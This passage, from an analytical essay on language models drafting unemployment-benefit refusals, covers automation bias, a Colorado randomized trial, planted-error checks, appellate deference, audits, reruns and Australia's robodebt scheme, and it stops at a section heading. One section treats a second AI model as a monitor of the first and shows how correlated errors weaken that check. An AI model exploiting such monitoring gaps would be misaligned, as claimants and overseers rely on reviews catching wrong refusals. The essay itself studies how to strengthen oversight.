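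Explanations may make this worse. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, which the EDPS also reports, wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices significantly worse when they came with short, easy-to-follow explanations. A language model supplies that kind of explanation with every refusal. Neither study involved benefits officials, and a scan has a right answer, while a dispute about misconduct may not. That difference probably makes a wrong draft harder for an official to catch, because under a loose standard the file contains less evidence to contradict a well-argued draft.

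In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty with having people monitor machines. An organization automates a task because the machine does it better or faster, then asks a person to check that the machine does it properly. The person cannot repeat all the work in time, so they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The same difficulty applies to reviewing a language model's refusals, which nearly always look acceptable, whatever produced them.

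### The Colorado trial

The most direct evidence on benefits officials working with a language model comes from a randomized trial in Colorado. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for fact-finding, the stage before a decision when an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. One model suggested topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator picked from these or added others, and a second model drafted the questions. Claimants' data could not leave the state's secure system, so the researchers trained small open models to run inside it. These models were far weaker than the best models of 2026.

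Eight adjudicators worked on 200 historical claims in which the worker had resigned, none of which they had handled originally. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator alternated weekly between using the tool and working without it. They produced 788 draft questionnaires, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through. Six people from the agency's quality team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of questionnaires, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent or the model's unedited draft.

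| Comparison | Which the reviewers preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool and without it | No clear difference | 750 |
| Model alone and historical questions | Model 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% | 90 |
| Adjudicators without the tool and historical questions | Adjudicators 56%, historical 26% | 105 |
| Adjudicators with the tool and model alone | Adjudicators with the tool, strongly | 202 |

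The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero. It sped up some cases that were already quick, but in complex ones the time spent editing canceled out the time saved on drafting. Questionnaires grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, although only half thought it saved them time, so a staff survey alone would have supported buying it.

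So the model beat the agency's past work but did not help the people in the trial. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators, whom the agency chose, may have been more expert than average. They also had no backlog and could see the whole claim on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. The third row of the table is consistent with all three, since the same people also beat the historical questions without any help. More time and a clearer screen may therefore improve on the agency's past work as much as the model does.

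The researchers infer that the model would improve quality in a real backlog, when agencies hire many beginners, which is plausible but was not tested in the trial. The model's lead over the historical questions rests on 90 comparisons, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the reviewers had no real preference. The researchers also say the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, yet the quality team preferred the unaided adjudicators to the model alone. The best sign of a benefit comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their questionnaires were worse than their colleagues' without the tool and equally good with it. The tool may therefore make results depend less on which official gets the file, but the evidence for this comes from only two people.

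The trial's result on automation bias is encouraging. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and discarded it 1 percent of the time, and their edits improved the drafts. However, the trial tested questions, not final decisions. A poor refusal denies the worker the benefit, which is worse than the extra round of letters a poor question may cause. Nobody planted mistakes in the drafts, so the 22 percent figure doesn't show how many errors would have got through. People who know they are in a trial also probably edit more than people with 200 files waiting.

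### Blind decisions, hidden recommendations and planted mistakes

In a blind second decision, the official decides the case from the file without seeing the model's answer, so that answer cannot anchor the official's judgment. A third person then reviews the cases where the two disagree. If the model and the official are each wrong in 10 percent of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1 percent. They disagree in 18 percent, and those cases go to the third person. In practice their mistakes are partly related, because a false report from an employer will mislead both. The larger problem is that the official does all the work the model was supposed to save, so few agencies would do this for every claim.

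A less demanding method is to hide the model's recommendation until the official has read the file and recorded a provisional view. In a 2022 study led by Riccardo Fogliato, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and those who had to commit to their own reading first agreed with the tool less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore protects independence but loses some good advice, and people who have committed themselves may defend their first view. The official still needs time to read the file, though the model can write the letter.

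Planted mistakes address a different weakness, people's tendency to miss things that rarely occur. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. To counter this, airports insert fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the technique for overseeing automated decisions, but cites no measurement of how much it helps.

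A benefits agency could put drafts with known mistakes into the official's queue and block them from reaching claimants. This would measure the share of wrong drafts that officials correct, which can't be calculated from the override rate alone. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the model's real ones, such as a refusal that ignores one sentence in a witness statement. The agency would also need many of them, because an official who catches 12 out of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The results are therefore better for judging an office than for disciplining one official.

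### Green's case against relying on oversight

If review is this hard to do well, laws that require it may do harm. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies. Such policies let an agency use an algorithm if a person oversees it. Green argues from the experimental evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then makes the algorithm look safe without fixing its faults, and the agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who signed.

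This describes much current practice fairly well. Nevada officials answer doubts about their appeals tool by pointing to the referee's signature. Spatola (2026) finds in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on public-sector AI.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main control. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human review works. The public would then have a chance to examine the justification and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had democratic approval.

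One reply is to accept this criticism but still require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a paper on the Act, argues that oversight is still necessary but risks becoming an illusion of control unless the law makes its conditions explicit. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, take a similar view of benefits agencies. They think human oversight improves results and adds context that a system lacks, although they admit there is little research on which forms work. They also ask agencies to consider first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, which is close to Green's position.

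Another reply is that people can do the job. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green concedes this example. The screeners also had information from the call and the county's records, so a strange score stood out. A Nevada referee who has heard the witnesses has independent information too, but many officials do not.

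The Allegheny case shows that Green's factual claim is too broad, but it does not justify the policies, since most of them don't address whether the reviewer has any such information. Green's proposal about evidence is the most useful part of the argument and does not depend on the rest. An agency that offers human review as its safeguard should have to show, using planted mistakes or a blind sample, how many wrong decisions its reviewers stop.

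### A second model as reviewer

Some people would have another AI model do the review. Palmer notes in *The red flag for AI?* that official guidance in Jersey does not yet consider review by independent AI models. A second model meets some of the six conditions better than an official does. It can read a 6,000-word file in seconds, it doesn't tire after a hundred cases, and, unlike an official, it can't lose a promotion for disagreeing with the first decision.

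A second model is a weaker check on the first when the two make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in 10 percent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 percent. If the second shares half the first model's mistakes, the review upholds a wrong decision in 5 percent of all cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

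A new session with the same model provides almost no independence, and a different vendor's model provides only some, because developers train on much of the same public text. The agency can also create shared errors. If its lawyers misread the good-cause rule and write that misreading into both models' instructions, the models will produce the same wrong result. A more independent check would use a different developer's model, instructions that another team wrote from the statute, and the original documents without the first model's summary or decision. Hiding the first decision matters because, in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, showing it made one company's model more likely to change the answer and another's slightly less likely. The wording of the reviewer's task also matters, as it did for Arunkumar V's checkers.

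The agency can measure the second model's performance as it does a person's, by giving it a set of the first model's known mistakes and counting how many it finds. Even a good score would not make it a human reviewer in European law, where the test is whether a person had real influence on the decision. It is best used to choose files for that person to review. If it passes on only the files on which the models disagree, the official will never see the mistakes that both models make, so the official also needs a random sample of the files on which they agree.

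## How closely an appeal body should examine a model's decision

If a model wrongly refuses a claim and the official who checks the draft misses the mistake, only an appeal can correct it. The appeal's outcome depends partly on the standard of review and on deference, the weight a reviewing body gives to the first decision-maker's view. Courts and legislatures settled both of these when every first decision-maker was a person.

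### One disputed resignation under four standards

Suppose a delivery driver argues with a supervisor and then texts, "I'm done." An hour before the driver's shift the next morning, the supervisor deletes all the driver's shifts from the schedule. The employer reports that the driver resigned. The driver claims unemployment benefits, saying that the message meant "done for today" and that the supervisor then ended the job. A model reads the file, finds that the driver resigned without good cause, and refuses the claim.

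| Standard of review | When the reviewer overturns the finding | The driver's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | A dismissal seems more likely than a resignation | The driver wins if the reviewer leans even slightly toward dismissal |
| Clear error | The reviewer is firmly convinced that the finding is a mistake | A slight leaning is not enough, so the driver probably loses |
| Substantial evidence | No reasonable decider could have made the finding on this record | The text message probably supports the finding, so the driver loses |
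| Arbitrary or capricious action | The reasoning has a serious defect | The result depends on how the letter deals with the deleted shifts |

Merits tribunals decide the case afresh. American appeal courts look for clear error when they review a trial judge's findings of fact. Courts often apply the substantial evidence standard to an agency's findings after a formal hearing. That standard takes its wording from a 1938 Supreme Court case that required more than a "mere scintilla" of evidence, as Bernick explains in *Is Judicial Deference to Agency Fact-Finding Unlawful?*

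The ban on arbitrary or capricious action comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs US federal agencies. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, list the classic defects: relying on factors that Congress did not intend, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A court could send the case back if the driver's letter never mentioned the deleted shifts, but the refusal would probably survive if one sentence explained the deletion as the employer's response to a resignation. A language model will nearly always write that sentence, so this standard is easier to pass when a model drafts the decision.

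Reviewers usually defer less on questions of law than on questions of fact. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A model's finding that "the driver resigned" looks factual but may rest on a legal rule, for example if the agency's instructions tell the model to treat any ambiguous message as a resignation unless the worker withdraws it. A reviewer who has not seen the instructions cannot tell which standard to apply.

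### Which grounds for deference survive

According to *Article III Agency Adjudication and the Origins of the Appellate* (2022), American courts took their approach to agencies from the way appeal courts treat trial courts, which came from the way judges treat juries. The reviewing court uses only the record from below and sends the case back if it needs more evidence. This approach makes most sense when the first decider saw the witnesses. A model that decided from a file has no such advantage over an appeal body with the same file. In a process like Nevada's, the referee did see the witnesses, so the appeal body should defer to any view the referee formed at the hearing, if the record shows that it was formed before the referee read the draft.

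Another ground for deference is expertise. An official who has handled thousands of claims knows how employers word their reports and which explanations tend to be true. A model may draw on more law than any official, but a reviewer need not assume it has expertise, because the agency can test how well it decides a given kind of claim.

An appeal body has reason to defer to officials' policy choices because officials answer to elected politicians. That reason can apply to what officials wrote in the model's instructions, within the limits of the statute. It does not apply to leanings that the model acquired in training, and it has little bearing on factual questions, such as whether a driver resigned.

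Saving time is the reason for deference that still applies best when a model made the first decision, because a court that reheard every claim would repeat the agency's work. However, an agency that saves money by using a model can afford closer review, and deferring to a refusal that took seconds to produce preserves little human effort.

Courts cannot see into officials' minds either, so they check procedure instead. *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that courts should not extend this compromise to AI. They accept it for officials because government cannot do without people, whereas an agency chooses to use a model. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower and transparency laws encourage them to be honest. This argument is persuasive, but the essay goes too far in suggesting that an agency in some sense considers race whenever its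 model learned from social media containing racist remarks. Officials have heard such remarks too. The remarks matter only if they affect decisions, which an agency can test.

### Tests of models' legal judgment

The best-known test of a model as a judge used one appeal in a war crimes case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to repeat an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing it to behave more like a judge, and none worked.

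Most people want similar cases decided alike whether or not the defendant is likable, so this is not obviously a point against the model. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a later experiment on choosing which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models made none. Posner still opposes AI judges, partly because their stated reasons may not be what produced their decisions, and partly because they learn the official account of law from published opinions, which leave out much of how judges really decide.

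A Polish study from November 2025 tested whether models could write a judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for the chamber that hears appeals about public contracts. Two were commercial models from spring 2025, and the third, Bielik, was a much smaller Polish one. The official examining committee marked their written judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50:

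| Model | Total | Points for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 0 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 0 |

The models could search earlier rulings, while the human candidates relied on their own knowledge. GPT-4.1 still cited irrelevant rulings, and Claude cited articles of law that do not exist. The committee considered Claude's outcome largely correct but its reasoning badly flawed. In a separate test on 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 percent accuracy on yes-or-no formal points, such as whether an appellant had notified the public body.

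The exam covered only one case, and the published comments are not entirely consistent. According to them, Claude wrongly named a one-member panel instead of a three-member one, and GPT-4.1 wrongly named several members when the case required one. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance. The gap between formal checks and legal reasoning is still a reason to test the two separately.

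*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a more favorable result from comparing criminal sentences by models and human judges. Every model strayed less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and the researchers infer that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately. That inference is too strong, and the result is better evidence of consistency. A clerk who copied the judges' average would get a perfect score without judging anything, and if the judges shared a bias, the average would have it too.

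Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, suggests measuring accuracy by how often a model matches the decisions that human judges reach on appeal. A benefits agency could take old claims that a tribunal had decided afresh, give the model the original files, and compare how often the model and the original official agreed with the tribunal. The tribunal must not have deferred to the official, since that would inflate the official's agreement rate. The sample would also include only people who appealed. Hasday starts from baseball, where human umpires miscall about 8 percent of pitches and even critics of the automated system accept that it is more accurate. Baseball has radar to track each pitch, but there is no comparable tool for establishing what happened in a quarrel between a driver and a supervisor.

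Together, these tests are reasonable evidence that models have expertise in applying clear rules consistently. The tests did not cover deciding which of two people had described a conversation truthfully, so they do not justify deference to the finding that the driver resigned.

### Deferring to the agency that adopts the output

An agency can argue that the model's expertise is irrelevant because an official adopted the output, so the decision belongs to the agency and should get the usual deference. In May 2026, a federal court accepted that such decisions belong to the government, though against the government's wishes. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity,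 equity and inclusion. They used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. The government told the court that ChatGPT had only supplied context. The court replied that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" and found the cancellations unconstitutional.

The ruling makes an agency responsible for the output it adopts, including any defects, but does not establish how closely a court should examine that output. Ascher and Lewis argue that even under the ordinary standard, an agency must explain how it chose the model, instructed it and checked its results, as courts already require for mathematical models. They are writing about regulations, which affect many people at once and usually come with a long public explanation, whereas an agency that refuses a single claim rarely explains its choice of software.

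*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a Harvard Law Review note that is also about regulations, concludes that an agency could probably satisfy a court with data on how it designed, trained and tested a model, even if nobody could explain a particular output. But the note warns that formal compliance may not make the agency transparent, accountable or rational. In one hypothetical case, the Social Security Administration uses a model that is as accurate as human deciders when it rates a disability claim very likely or very unlikely to succeed. The agency automatically approves the claims rated very likely to succeed and moves those rated very unlikely to a slower track. Test results might justify adopting that system, but a claimant on the slower track could not learn from them what was wrong with the claim.

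Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, argues that a court cannot evaluate an AI adjudicator's reasoning as it would that of an administrative law judge, the official who conducts formal hearings in federal agencies. Leis therefore sets out to design a separate standard for reviewing findings of fact that an agency's AI makes in formal adjudication, one that fits the existing Act so that courts need not wait for Congress. The limited scope is sensible, because deference depends most on who decided when the question is one of fact. But the standard would not cover many claimants, since the Act does not govern state agencies and most first decisions on benefits involve no formal hearing.

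Some judges are suspicious of AI even as an aid. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in work on an election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". This warning to judges does not give courts a method for reviewing an agency.

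When facts are disputed, the better default is for an appeal body to give no deference to the model's findings, because a model that read only the file has almost none of the advantages that justify deference. Merits tribunals already work this way. The change would matter most on appeal boards and in courts that now accept an agency's findings whenever some evidence supports them.

### Deference to audit

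*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a compromise called "deference to audit". A court would ask whether the agency had tested, monitored and documented its system to a set standard, with independent verification. If so, the court would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not simply by arguing that AI is untrustworthy.

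The agency would prove compliance with a "Model and System Dossier", which becomes part of the record of any decision that relies on the system. The dossier covers:

- the system's task, and whether the people who review its output ever actually use their discretion;
- the data used to train it and the data it processes;
- its error rates, broken down by type of case and group of people;
- attempts to make it fail, and what the agency did about the failures;
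- the plan for noticing when accuracy declines, for example because a new illness changes disability claims;
- the explanations it can produce and their known limitations;
- every change to the system, with the reasons;
- the officials responsible for it, and any limits that the vendor places on disclosure.

Caputo would also require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects when its model changes materially. A change is material if it significantly affects the share of claims granted, the factors behind decisions, the treatment of different groups or the system's basic design. If the new model in effect applies a different rule, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for amending the rule. Citron made a similar argument about the mistranslated rules in Colorado's benefits software.

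A new model can grant the same share of claims as the old one and still decide many of them differently. Suppose an agency runs both models on the same 1,000 files, and each refuses 300. If only 240 of those refusals are the same, then 60 people lose benefits that the old model would have granted, and another 60 gain them. The refusal rate stays at 30 percent, but 12 percent of claimants get a different result. An agency should therefore compare the models file by file.

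The main weakness of deferring to an audit is that a good average is weak evidence about any one case, particularly one that someone has appealed. Suppose an audit correctly finds that 95 percent of a model's refusals are right, so that 50 of every 1,000 are wrong. If 60 percent of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 10 percent of the others do, the appeal body receives 30 wrong refusals and 95 right ones. Of the appealed refusals, 24 percent are wrong, compared with 5 percent of all refusals. If the wrongly refused were no more likely to appeal than the others, the share would stay at 5 percent, but the audit still could not identify which of the appealed refusals were wrong.

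The presumption also favors the side with more resources. To rebut it, the driver would need to understand the dossier and find a flaw that professional auditors had missed. Caputo acknowledges that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots and that outside government auditors would need more technical staff. Caputo also accepts that the proposal fails if audits do not stay cheap as systems become more complex.

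An audit is still good evidence on whether an agency should use a model at all, and it can help an appeal body decide what to examine more closely. If the dossier shows that the model is often wrong about disputed resignations, the driver can rely on that without hiring an expert. But the appeal body should not presume from the audit that this driver resigned.

### What a court can find out

Courts may struggle to examine even a well-documented system. In British judicial review, as Sales explains, the court hears expert evidence only when necessary and does not routinely order the authority to hand over documents. It relies on the duty of candour, under which the authority must volunteer the relevant facts, including those that hurt its case. But even a candid authority cannot explain a vendor's system that it does not understand.

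Sales suggests several adjustments. Courts could accept more expert evidence and let each side question the other's experts. The duty of candour could apply before a case begins, because a claimant needs information to show that there is an arguable case. Courts could extend the usual three-month time limit. They could also make the standard of review depend on how opaque the system is, which would give agencies a reason to choose systems they can explain.

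The most useful suggestion is from Sales, who would require the authority to explain how its system works where there are signs of a wider problem, since it holds the information. Caputo's presumption would instead put the burden on the person challenging the decision once the agency has passed its audit. Sales's approach is the better starting point for an individual claimant, although Sales also warns that expert evidence will be slow and expensive. Few benefit claims are worth the cost of two experts, so tribunals that can examine the facts themselves will matter more than courts.

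### The record of a model's decision

Caputo's dossier describes a system, but the driver also needs a record of how the system handled the individual claim. Falco argues that a tribunal's ordinary duty to produce the material behind its decision may now include what the tribunal gave the AI. Canadian courts have not yet accepted this argument, but they should, because each part of the record can reveal a different kind of mistake.

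| Part of the record | What it could reveal in the driver's case |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | A rule that treats every ambiguous message as a resignation |
| Model version and settings | Which system decided, and how much its output varies by chance |
| Retrieved documents | Software that fetched the wrong statute or missed the work schedule |
| Successive drafts, with the model's working | An earlier draft that granted the claim |
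| Human edits, with times | An official who changed only the greeting, or never opened the schedule |

The instructions given to a model can be valuable evidence. In the humanities grants case, the staff's question to ChatGPT made the government's motive plain, and claimants rarely obtain such direct evidence of motive. Retrieved documents also matter because many systems search a database and add the results to the model's input. In some tests, Nevada's tool failed to gather information from all the documents, and a reader of the finished ruling could easily think the missing evidence had been considered and rejected.

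American agencies usually keep internal drafts out of the record so that officials can think and argue candidly. This reason does not apply to a model's drafts, because a model does not write less candidly when someone may read them later. It applies more strongly to an official's private notes, but a log of which files the official opened and what text they changed does not reveal private advice.

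Vendors may object that the instructions or settings are trade secrets. Caputo would let courts order disclosure to the claimant's experts under a duty of confidentiality, and Sales expects British courts to use similar arrangements. Caputo concludes that a vendor's system should not make decisions that affect people's rights if it is so secret that nobody can evaluate it.

### Running the case again

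With a complete record, the agency can run the same model on the same file again. A single repeat proves little because the output may vary, but many repeats show how consistently the model reaches the same result. If it refuses the driver's claim in 98 of 100 runs, the original refusal was not a chance result. The refusal may still be wrong, since a model with a bad instruction will repeat the same mistake.

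If the model refuses a claim in 55 runs and grants it in 45, chance largely decided the outcome. A person should then decide the case without deferring to the refusal. Posner made a similar point in the lecture, saying that in a very close case a human should "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

If the model refuses a claim in 11 runs out of 20, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 34 to 74 percent. Even if it refuses in all 20, it might still grant the claim one time in ten. A few hundred runs give a much more precise estimate and cost little compared with a hearing. The agency should publish the number of runs in advance, so that it can't stop as soon as the results look favorable.

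Reruns can also test a particular complaint. If the driver suspects that an instruction about ambiguous messages caused the refusal, the agency can remove it and run the file again. A drop from 98 refusals in 100 runs to 20 would be strong evidence that the instruction mattered. The tribunal or court would still have to decide whether the instruction was lawful.

If the vendor has withdrawn the version that decided the claim, a rerun on its successor shows only what the successor would do. The successor may well agree, since *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much less disagreement between models than between people, even across model families, settings and instruction wordings. But the two models may share an error, and their agreement cannot show whether the old one relied on something improper. An agency that cannot reproduce its decision should therefore lose any deference it might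 have had. Sales notes that courts already draw adverse inferences when a party could call a witness to explain the facts and fails to do so. The same principle could apply to an agency that let the only means of testing its decision disappear.

### Who should decide next

A merits tribunal that finds for the driver can substitute its own decision, and the agency then has to pay. This is the best remedy when the record is complete, because the driver does not have to wait for another decision. A court on judicial review usually sets the refusal aside and sends the claim back to the agency, which then has to choose whether a person or a model will decide it again.

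Returning the same file to the same model makes little sense. If the model refuses 55 percent of the time, the driver has a 45 percent chance of winning for reasons unrelated to the merits. If it refuses 98 percent of the time, the second decision will almost certainly be another refusal. The same model could reasonably decide again only if something relevant had changed, for example if a missing wage record had arrived in a claim that depends on earnings.

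Using a corrected model is appropriate when the mistake was in the instructions or the document search. The agency should first show, on a set of test files, that the correction works and has not caused new errors. That may take weeks, and an individual claimant should not have to wait for it.

The driver's case should go to a person, because the dispute is about what two people meant and did. The reviewer should be able to question the driver and the supervisor, and should form a view before seeing the model's refusal.

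Caputo suggests that where an AI handles large numbers of claims, courts may often do better to leave its decisions in force while the agency fixes the defect. Setting them all aside could overwhelm the agency and harm people whom the defect did not affect. That concern does not apply to a single appeal, where leaving the refusal in force only leaves the driver unpaid.

In England and Wales, the High Court must generally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. An agency might try to prove this with a hundred identical refusals from its model. These would show that the model is consistent, but not what a decision-maker who followed the law would have done, which is what the court has to consider.

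## Robodebt and other automated schemes that appeals failed to stop

If the driver wins on appeal but the agency keeps reading ambiguous messages as resignations, the appeal helps only the driver. Something similar happened on a large scale in Australia's robodebt scheme. Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the Dutch tax authority's handling of childcare benefits also harmed thousands of people who had a right to appeal. These schemes used fixed rules or risk scores instead of language models, so they are much better evidence about appeals than about how well a model would decide. In each place, an established appeal system failed for years to stop the harm.

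### How robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 until November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later traced how it began and why nobody stopped it. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the yearly income in their tax records. Benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, which a yearly total does not show, so the department's software spread the total evenly across the year.

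Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and claims benefits with no income in the second half. The person earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reported this correctly. But the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. Under a simplified rule that takes away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100, the person seems to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights:

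apparent debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

Income averaging can produce a debt when the true debt is zero, because it gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. In his lecture *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026), the law professor Terry Carney notes that the department's own data showed that fewer than one client in ten had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford writes on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that the method suited students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

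Before Robodebt, the department also matched tax data, but officials investigated the mismatches. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7 percent of mismatches led to debts. Robodebt removed the investigation. The Commission's report, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, describes business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The department had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and at the scheme's peak it raised 20,000 a week.

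A government that demands money normally has to prove the debt, but robodebt required the recipient to disprove it. If the recipient sent nothing, the department used the average. The person in the example would have needed payslips or an employer's letter showing that the job ended halfway through the year. Since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, the payslips could be more than five years old, and the employer might have closed. The department steered people to a website and for a time deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its notices. Parliament had also removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts, and the Commission recommended restoring the limit.

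### Tribunal rulings that nobody had to follow

Before they could appeal to a tribunal, recipients had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, a step that no statute required, and then go through an internal review by another officer. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the department also delayed making a formal final decision, or refused to make one. Australian tribunals can generally review only final decisions, so these people could only keep arguing with the department or give up. Carney estimates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

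The few people who reached the tribunal usually won. Carney, who had been a part-time tribunal member for almost 40 years, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was an unlawful way to raise a debt, and did so four more times that year. According to the Commission's count for the whole tribunal, reported in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, members were not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate in 431 cases and accepted averaging in another 114. The department lost on this point in 79 percent of the 545 cases. The Commission also found that the 114 decisions accepting averaging had not considered the legal provisions that might make it unlawful.

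Merits review worked for the people who appealed. But members heard these first-tier cases in private, the tribunal did not publish the decisions, and a ruling did not bind other members or the department in later cases. In *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), a University of Sydney interview, Carney adds that the government did not tell all the members about earlier rulings or mention them in later cases. A member with a new case might therefore have to work out the legal problem from scratch, and recipients could not cite rulings in other people's cases because they had no way to read them.

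The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where hearings and decisions were public. It did not appeal any of the roughly 210 rulings that Carney counts against the scheme's legality. One recipient took a case to the second tier in 2018, but by then the department had accepted that it must use that person's actual fortnightly earnings, so averaging was no longer in dispute.

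An agency is entitled to think that a tribunal member has made a mistake, and the department could cite the 114 decisions in support of its view. But it should then have appealed to find out who was right. The Commission found that it instead "felt free to reject the reasoning" in decisions against it and kept averaging incomes. In early 2017 the tribunal had directed the department to explain in writing why the debts were lawful, but according to Austaxpolicy, it gave no legal basis for them. Carney, who is not a neutral source on this dispute, concluded that the department avoided appeals because a public defeat would have ended the whole scheme. The Commission reached the same conclusion.

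Government officials also failed to read, act on or report warnings about the scheme. The official who ran internal reviews admitted never reading a key 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In August 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice to the Department of Social Services that averaging was not permitted, but the department neither acted on the draft nor obtained a final version. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, left doubts about the scheme's legality out of the office's reports. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two people, one of whom had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

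### The Amato case and the settlements

Judicial review eventually ended the scheme. In 2019 a university student, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, asked the Federal Court to rule on whether averaging was legal. The department then reduced the student's debt to zero, which weakened the case because courts are reluctant to rule on a debt that no longer exists. Any agency can avoid an unfavourable precedent this way, by giving one claimant everything they ask for.

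Legal Aid had a second client, Deanna Amato. On November 27, 2019, with the government's consent, the court declared her debt invalid. An average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so a decision that relied on it alone was irrational in the legal sense. That month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averages.

Carney had reached much the same conclusion 32 months earlier, but this time a court reached it in public, and the reasoning covered every debt based on averaging alone. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averages. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) puts the refunds at about A$746 million for 381,000 people. By Carney's figures, the scheme raised a total of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government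 had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion.

Members of the Robodebt class action later appealed, arguing that the original compensation was inadequate, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved that settlement on June 23, 2026, eleven years after the pilot began.

### What Australia has repaired

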